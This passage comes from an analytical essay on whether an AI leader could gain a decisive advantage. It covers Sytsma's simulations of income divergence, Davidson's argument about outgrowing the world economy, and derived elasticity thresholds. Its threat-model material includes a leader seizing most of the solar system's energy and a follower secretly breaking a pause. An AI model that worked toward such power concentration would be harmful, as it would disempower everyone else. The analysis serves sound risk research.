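In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all three gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, learning and adoption are both 0.9, and reinvestment is 0.1. The equations imply that, if hardware were plentiful, the logarithm of the income ratio would eventually double every year. When scarce hardware is the bottleneck, doubling takes four and a half years.

The bottleneck therefore slows the leader greatly but does not stop it. Once the loop reaches its long-run pace, an income ratio of 2 becomes 4 after four and a half years, 16 after nine years and 256 after thirteen and a half. The follower faces the same scarcity with less money to overcome it. If reinvestment were below 0.036 instead of 0.1, every gap would close.

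The claim that scarce compute keeps a lead finite holds only if the compute ratio, κ, stops growing. Sytsma's third loop seriously challenges this claim because it could keep κ rising.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range (per year) | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Closing of the technology gap, f_Q | −0.50 to 0.30 | Obsolescence of research; forecasts of a software explosion |
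| Closing of the deployment gap, f_D | 0.09 to 0.36 | Spread of smartphones |
| Closing of the hardware gap, f_H | 0.10 to 0.37 | Construction times for chip factories and data centers |
| Learning, c_L, and adoption, c_A | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |
| Hardware bottleneck, c_B | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Reinvestment, c_R | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |

An AI worker is 1 to 16 times as productive as a person. The leader's head start lasts 3 to 24 months and gives it at most a sevenfold lead in technology, deployment or hardware.

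Sytsma counts how often the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If they start with equal incomes, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

| Length of head start | Share reaching 100-fold, fast investment | Share reaching 100-fold, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
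| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The gap reached 100-fold in 51% of the simulations and was on course to close in 21%. In the other 28%, it met a condition for divergence, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. So an advantage can be "decisive" by Sytsma's definition and still be too small for most people to notice.

Self-improving technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 82, reinvestment drove 80 and the loop between deployment and learning drove two. According to a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it.

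### Why so many simulations diverge

These percentages depend heavily on the range for f_Q and are not probabilities. Five-eighths of that range is negative, and a negative f_Q guarantees divergence. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have had self-improving technology. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the 1,500 or so without it.

The bottleneck argument concerns the sign of f_Q. If scarce compute caps research effort, a head start in algorithms fades, so f_Q is positive. The 5% is the relevant estimate for someone who accepts the cap, and the 78% for someone who expects a software intelligence explosion. The average of the two mainly reflects how much of the range Sytsma gave to each view.

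Sytsma bases the extreme value of f_Q on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation would speed up software progress. The calculation assumes a fourfold speedup, counts half of software progress, and leaves a quarter of the gain with the leader. The log of the technology gap between leader and follower then grows by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies the log of the gap by 0.5 to get its yearly growth, so when the log doubles, it also grows twice as fast. The two rates are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the gap in the model widens much faster than the original estimate implies.

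The ranges also show how much scarce hardware matters. Among draws with a positive f_Q, about 86% meet the condition for the deployment loop, which would run if hardware were plentiful. About 47% meet the condition for reinvestment. The deployment loop hardly ever reached a 100-fold gap by itself because the leader's deployment kept hitting the hardware limit, and the slower reinvestment loop then took over.

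Two of Sytsma's other assumptions probably err in opposite directions. Sytsma assumes that the technology gap takes at least 2.3 years to halve, whereas in Gan's model of the AI race, diffusion would halve a capability gap in under seven months. At that speed, fewer than 3% of draws would meet the reinvestment condition. Sytsma also notes that if catch-up became stronger as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit.

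Reinvestment, on the other hand, looks too weak. In the middle of Sytsma's ranges, a leader with permanently twice the follower's income ends up with only 16% more hardware. If both blocs spent the same share of their income on hardware at the same prices, the leader would end up with twice as much. In the equations, c_R would then equal f_H, and the gaps would grow whenever there was any learning. This result depends on hardware raising income in full proportion, which follows from assuming that AI replaces people perfectly.

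### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma reran the simulations that reached a 100-fold lead, this time with the follower adopting one of two policies when the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

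| Follower's policy | 100-fold gap avoided, self-improving technology | 100-fold gap avoided, other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support early action for self-improving technology, since strong denial avoided the 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if it started early enough. But without self-improvement, the policy's strength matters a lot. Strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial from the same starting point, and its success varied little among the earlier starting points.

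The policies fail against self-improving technology partly because Sytsma gave them small effects. Even strong denial changes f_Q by only 0.06, while f_Q can be as low as −0.5, so it rarely turns self-improvement off. Sytsma also assumes that a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income can impose chip restrictions on the leader and keep them in place for the rest of the 20 years. At present, the leader, the United States, imposes such restrictions on its main follower.

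### If the economy still needs people

In Appendix B, Sytsma drops the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor. The income gap still has the same components, but effective labor now rises less than proportionally with deployment. Sytsma finds that imperfect substitution doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage, and that it can make deployment matter more or less, depending on how much AI each bloc already uses.

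The appendix also says that as AI labor becomes abundant, extra deployment comes close to raising effective labor proportionally. Under its formula, this is true only if the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labor is above 1. If AI already supplies 100 times as much labor as people do, another 1% of AI labor raises effective labor by 0.91% when the elasticity is 2, but by only 0.01% when it is 0.5, because human work has become the bottleneck.

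Even so, the reinvestment loop can survive in this model. If extra AI labor added nothing to income, about 38% of draws with a positive f_Q would still meet the condition for divergence, compared with 47% before. Technology, Q, raises the productivity of people and AI equally, so a leader that learns from wide use of AI would become better even at work AI can't do. If its discoveries mostly improved work that AI already does, weak links would hold back its income much more than they do in Sytsma's model.

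### Davidson's argument for outgrowing the world

Davidson's essay for Forethought bases its argument on the size of economies rather than the feedback from a technological lead. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. If this makes growth faster than exponential, the larger of two economies gains a growing share of their combined output.

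In an example from Forethought, one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the larger one 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the larger economy is still 14 years ahead, but that lead now equals seven doublings, so it produces 128 times as much.

The argument works only if growth becomes very fast. On the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two growth paths, where growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, the same initial advantage of 50% would rise to at most 66%.

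### Trade and the need for a majority

Trade is the first obstacle Davidson considers. Countries that trade with one another can grow like a single large economy. If the United States produced a quarter of world output and stopped trading, the countries producing the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc must therefore produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

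Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest with 40%, they don't trade, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its output. When the larger bloc has doubled its output, its share is 67%. After tenfold growth it is 86%, and after hundredfold growth 98%.

Davidson thinks the leading AI country could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72% of the total, and China would produce about two-thirds if it did the same. The comparison with Britain is weak, because Britain took 400 years and never came close to a majority. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a coalition they would not need such growth.

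A majority bloc might also split. If 51 of 100 equally rich people outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer not to start. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

### No country makes everything itself

No country can make advanced chips alone, and to replace ASML's machines, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the company knows. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be expensive, but argues that rapid growth would soon make up for the loss. In his example, if every country's output fell to a third of its current level, recovery would take 37 years at today's growth rate, but about 19 months if output doubled every year. The leader might not have to cut off trade, since a credible threat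 to do so could win it better terms. It could also withdraw gradually.

This works only if the leader loses about the same share of its output as everyone else. If a bloc with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would have equal output. A supplier that nobody can replace also has bargaining power. In the online discussion of the Forethought essay, Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI developer instead. A leader might therefore have to give such companies a large share of the gains, which would make it harder to outgrow their home countries.

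### How production abroad spreads technology

Davidson finds one objection the most convincing, which is that technology spreads from leaders to followers. Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed, and followers could likewise take apart imported robots to copy them or distill a rival's AI. Just by announcing its reasoning model o1, OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build.

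The most profitable use of advanced AI would probably spread technology further. AI's thinking is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to tell German workers how to build better robots with their existing machines. The first generation of robots would then be in Germany, where it could build the next. If several AI companies competed for this business, German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. The German government could tax the output whether or not these companies competed.

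To outgrow the world, a leader would have to forbid many of these sales. Each sale makes the seller and the buyer richer, but the buyer's country also learns how to make the product. This harms the leading country as a whole rather than any single company, so the government would have to step in, at the risk of losing customers to Chinese AI companies. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led coalition that extends its chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

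Kokotajlo objected that copying happens at human speed. If AI makes the leader's progress 100 times faster, but German engineers still need months to understand a new product, the product will be obsolete before they can make it. Davidson had assumed that the Germans would have good AI too, bought from American companies or supplied by a Chinese developer six months behind. He then agreed that in a very fast software explosion, AI six months behind might be too slow at reverse engineering.

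Kokotajlo also compared factories in Germany to the factories European colonizers built abroad, which did not make the colonies powerful. The comparison is partly apt if American companies own the robots and keep the designs secret. But Germany has its own government, which can tax the factories or take a share in them, so where the factories are would matter more than it did in a colony.

A single company could avoid some of these leaks because it would make only the sales that served its own plan. But it would need more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. In Davidson's example, a company that starts with $1 trillion of capital would pass that total only if its capital doubled every month for nine months. In a later comment on the Forethought essay, he said this was more plausible than he had first thought, because the company would have better AI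 by the end of a software explosion. He would still bet against it.

### When a finite capability ratio gives an unbounded economic one

If two developers' research effort is capped, the long-run ratio of their effective compute is κ^(1+r). This result can be combined with Sytsma's reinvestment loop, although neither Sytsma nor Davidson does this calculation. If a 1% rise in effective compute raises income by η%, the ratio of the developers' incomes is κ^(η(1+r)).

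If both sides spend the same share of their income on chips at the same prices, the leader buys κ^(η(1+r)) times as many new chips as the follower. If η(1+r) is below 1, this multiple is smaller than the compute ratio κ, so each year's purchases reduce the ratio. If η(1+r) is above 1, the compute and income ratios both grow without limit. The threshold for η is 0.56 at r = 0.8 and 0.45 at r = 1.2.

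Below the threshold, reinvestment still magnifies any outside advantage. The table shows the long-run compute ratio when the leader spends twice as large a share of its income on chips as the follower.

| η | Compute ratio if r = 0.8 | Compute ratio if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | Unbounded |

Nobody has measured η, and it probably differs greatly between companies and countries. An AI company earns nearly all its revenue from its models, so it could cross the threshold while AI is still a small part of the national economy. For a country, η is probably low today. It would rise as AI took over more work, but if some essential tasks still needed people, it would fall again once AI labor became abundant. Diffusion also weakens the loop, because a follower that copies the leader's algorithms narrows the gap in effective compute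 and therefore in income.

Even an economy above the threshold would eventually reach the limits of technology, and Davidson expects other countries to catch up once the leader stops growing. A leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's energy could keep its advantage even after its technology spread.

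## How large the elasticities can be before a lead becomes decisive

A leader has a better chance of winning a war, coercing a rival or outgrowing the world economy if its algorithms are far more efficient than its follower's. How large the ratio of their efficiencies can get depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute, and on r, the returns to research. For any ratio that someone considers dangerous, the growth equation gives values of σ and r that keep the leader below it. This calculation does not come from a published paper.

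Let D be the ratio at which a lead becomes decisive. Nobody knows its value, so the examples use 10, 100 and 1,000. Let τ be the leader's head start in automating research, and suppose that every developer automates research at the same level of algorithmic efficiency.

### The gap when the follower automates

Efficiency now grows at a rate g. If σ is below 1, automation can multiply the leader's research effort by at most m, the research speed limit. Its efficiency then grows at a rate of at most m·g. The true rate is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work (λ is at most 1 in Whitfill and Wu's model), and it falls further as ideas get harder to find. So when the follower automates, the ratio between the two is at most

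e^(m·g·τ)

If efficiency triples each year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1, and a six-month head start without any speedup gives a ratio of 1.7. With automation, the ratio is at most that number raised to the power m, which is 3 when m is 2 and 10 when m is 4.2.

To keep the ratio below D, m must be less than ln D/(g·τ). Inverting the formula for the speed limit then gives the largest safe elasticity:

σ = ln m / (ln m + ln(1/s))

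Here s is the compute weight, about two-thirds by Ho and Whitfill's central guess.

| Decisive ratio D | Head start | Largest safe m | Largest safe σ if s = 0.5 | Largest safe σ if s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 months | 8.4 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 6 months | 4.2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 12 months | 2.1 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 6 months | 8.4 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 6 months | 12.6 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

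The safe σ changes little with D. Even if a lead became decisive only at a ratio of a million, σ would have to be below 0.82 to prevent one, given equal weights and a six-month head start. The head start matters much more, because halving it has the same effect as squaring D. A government that wants to prevent a decisive lead might therefore learn more from finding out how far apart the developers are than from working out exactly what ratio would be dangerous.

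Outsiders may find that hard. Even METR, which saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and a rival would have even less evidence.

### Where the estimates of σ fall

The manufacturing estimate of 0.7 is close to the boundary for D = 10 and a six-month head start. At that elasticity, the ratio can be as high as 16 with equal weights, but only about 4 with s at two-thirds. Models of AI-driven growth usually put the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, according to Tadepalli, which would be just inside the boundary. But those values come mainly from estimates for capital and labor in the wider economy, so they add little independent evidence.

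Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates of σ for AI research, 2.58 and −0.10, lie on opposite sides of every limit in the table. A better experiment might not need much precision to be useful, because finding that σ is below 0.5 or above 0.9 would settle which side of nearly all these limits AI research is on.

Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests a rough minimum for σ. If AI assistance has doubled the growth rate of efficiency while compute grew as before, m must be at least 2, which requires a σ of at least 0.5 with equal weights, or 0.63 with s at two-thirds. But METR's estimates of the acceleration go as low as 1.1, and AI may not have caused all of it, so σ could be lower.

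### The gap in the long run

If the two developers have equal compute, the limit on σ is enough to keep the ratio below D permanently, because the follower repeats the leader's progress after a delay of τ and the leader's efficiency never grows faster than m·g.

A leader with more compute can keep extending its lead after the follower automates. If effort is capped, the ratio tends to κ^r, where κ is the compute ratio. This limit must also be below D, so r must be less than ln D/ln κ.

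| Compute ratio κ | Largest safe r if D = 10 | Largest safe r if D = 100 | Largest safe r if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.66 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 1.18 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Published central estimates of r run from 0.83 to 1.89. At κ = 4 and D = 10, all but the highest are too low to make the lead decisive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts American AI computing infrastructure at about ten times China's. At κ = 10, with D unchanged, only the lowest estimate is too low to make the lead decisive.

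These estimates don't all count research effort the same way, and the formula needs an r that counts both staff and compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives growth rates from which to calculate one. In logarithmic units, research compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, r is 0.96. A compute ratio of up to 11 would then be safe for D = 10, so a tenfold American advantage would be only just within the limit.

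### When the ratio overshoots

Keeping the elasticities within both limits does not always prevent a decisive lead if the leader has more compute. The long-run formula compares two developers that have both reached their maximum research effort. A follower with few chips takes much longer to reach that maximum, because its supply of AI researchers grows only as its algorithms improve.

Suppose κ is 4, r is 1.66, σ is 0.67, the compute weight is 0.5, λ is 1 and the head start is six months. These values just satisfy both limits for D = 10. But if each developer's AI labor grows in proportion to its efficiency, the ratio passes 10 after about five years and peaks at about 17 after 15 years, before slowly falling back toward 10. To keep the peak below 10, r would have to be below about 1.3.

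A stricter condition rules out every overshoot of this kind:

(κ·m)^r < D

It compares a leader already at its speed limit with a follower whose research automation hasn't sped up at all. With the same κ and σ, it requires r to be below 0.82. Values between 0.82 and 1.3 are probably safe too, but that depends on how quickly the follower's AI workforce grows.

Developers are unlikely to keep the same chips for 15 years, so the ratio's peak matters less than its passing 10 within five years. A government relying on the simple limits could see a safe gap when the follower automates and still face a decisive lead several years later.

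### Why exceeding the limits does not prove a lead decisive

The bound on the temporary gap ignores duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find. If the leader has unlimited AI labor from the first day, including these effects (λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, as in earlier examples) raises the largest safe σ for D = 10 and a six-month head start from 0.67 to 0.80. With s at two-thirds, it rises from 0.78 to 0.87.

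The difference between the bound and the growth equation's result grows quickly as m rises. According to Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, a speed limit below 30 is somewhat implausible. At m = 30, the bound allows a ratio of 14 million after six months, while the growth equation with these values of λ and β gives about 20. Someone who accepts Forethought's view of the speed limit therefore can't rule out a decisive lead, but doesn't have to expect one.

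The bound also assumes that the leader reaches its speed limit immediately. If σ were 1, there would be no limit, but with equal weights a leader would still need almost 18 times today's labor to reach the effort at which the bound equals 10. Needing that much labor offers some protection if automation is gradual, but very little if a developer can soon run millions of AI researchers.

### Faster progress and growing compute

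The examples assume that efficiency triples each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), the source of Tadepalli's main efficiency estimate, supports this figure. It found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models, and that better algorithms account for about threefold of that.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests faster progress, estimating that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, the safe σ for D = 10 and a six-month head start drops to 0.58 with equal weights, or 0.70 with s at two-thirds. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which Epoch AI also considers possible, the safe σ drops to 0.50 or 0.63, respectively. Uncertainty about g therefore matters roughly as much as uncertainty about the head start.

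Steadily growing compute doesn't necessarily change the limit on σ. Developers have been adding chips and staff for years, which has roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If a leader keeps adding compute at the same rate after it automates, its efficiency grows at most m times as fast as before and then slows down. But if it doubled its compute on the day it automated, that maximum would double too, and the limit on σ would fall from 0.67 to 0.52.

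The long-run limit is more vulnerable to growing compute, because κ may not stay constant. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If two developers started with equal compute, increased their spending at these rates and paid the same prices, κ^r would reach 10 in less than seven years at r = 1.2.

The limits are also much tighter if D refers to effective compute, which includes training compute. A leader with four times the training compute then reaches a combined ratio of 10 when it is only 2.5 times as efficient. With a six-month head start and equal weights, σ must be below 0.42 and r below 0.66. An analyst has to decide which ratio matters before using any of these thresholds.

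### How diffusion and secrecy change the head start

Diffusion lets the follower automate sooner. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion. If diffusion continues after the leader automates and the leader's progress becomes 4.2 times as fast, the follower automates after only 3.6 months, when the ratio is 4 instead of 10. This raises the safe σ for D = 10 from 0.67 to 0.77.

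Followers may be able to learn even faster than the frontier advances. The compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. This estimate includes improvements made after the first stage of training and describes the most efficient models at each level, so it is a better guide to how fast followers can catch up than to how fast the leader advances.

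A leader could instead stop sharing its methods on the day it automates. If diffusion had supplied half the follower's progress, the follower would need 12 months to automate instead of six, and the safe σ would be 0.52. If diffusion had supplied 80%, the follower would need almost two and a half years. The ratio would reach 15 in that time even if automation did not speed up the leader at all, so no value of σ would be safe. The 80% figure is probably too high, but secrecy could clearly matter as much as σ.

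### If σ changes

The gap when the follower automates depends on σ during the leader's head start. If the leader needs a year to reorganize its research around abundant AI labor, a low short-run σ protects a follower that is six months behind. That protection would disappear if AI systems could reorganize research in days or weeks, as Forethought suggests.

A later rise in σ would still affect the long-run gap. With κ at 4, D at 10 and s at two-thirds, the largest safe r falls from 1.66 to 1.07 if σ settles at 1, and to 0.62 if σ settles above 1. Most published central estimates of r exceed 1.07, and all of them exceed 0.62. The argument that a compute bottleneck keeps the ratio safe therefore requires σ to stay below 1 even after developers have had years to look for research methods that need less compute.

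### When a threshold matters more than a ratio

All these limits assume that a particular ratio makes a lead decisive. *Against racing to AGI* describes another possibility, that AI at some level gives a decisive advantage over anyone whose AI is even one level weaker. It suggests that progress may instead be continuous, so that no single step gives such an advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that the first developer of superintelligence would need a very rapid jump in military capability to gain a decisive advantage.

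Suppose such a threshold exists at 22 times the efficiency the developers had when they automated. With λ at 0.75, β at 0.5, σ at 0.7, equal weights and unlimited AI labor, the leader crosses it after two years. A follower with equal compute and a six-month delay crosses it six months after the leader, but one with a quarter of the compute takes more than four years longer than the leader. The leader would have those four years to use its advantage, even though the efficiency ratio never exceeds 8 and so would look safe by the standard of D = 10.

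However, a temporary lead may not be decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, two countries agree to pause for 36 months and the follower secretly continues. The follower overtakes the paused leader, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it before then.
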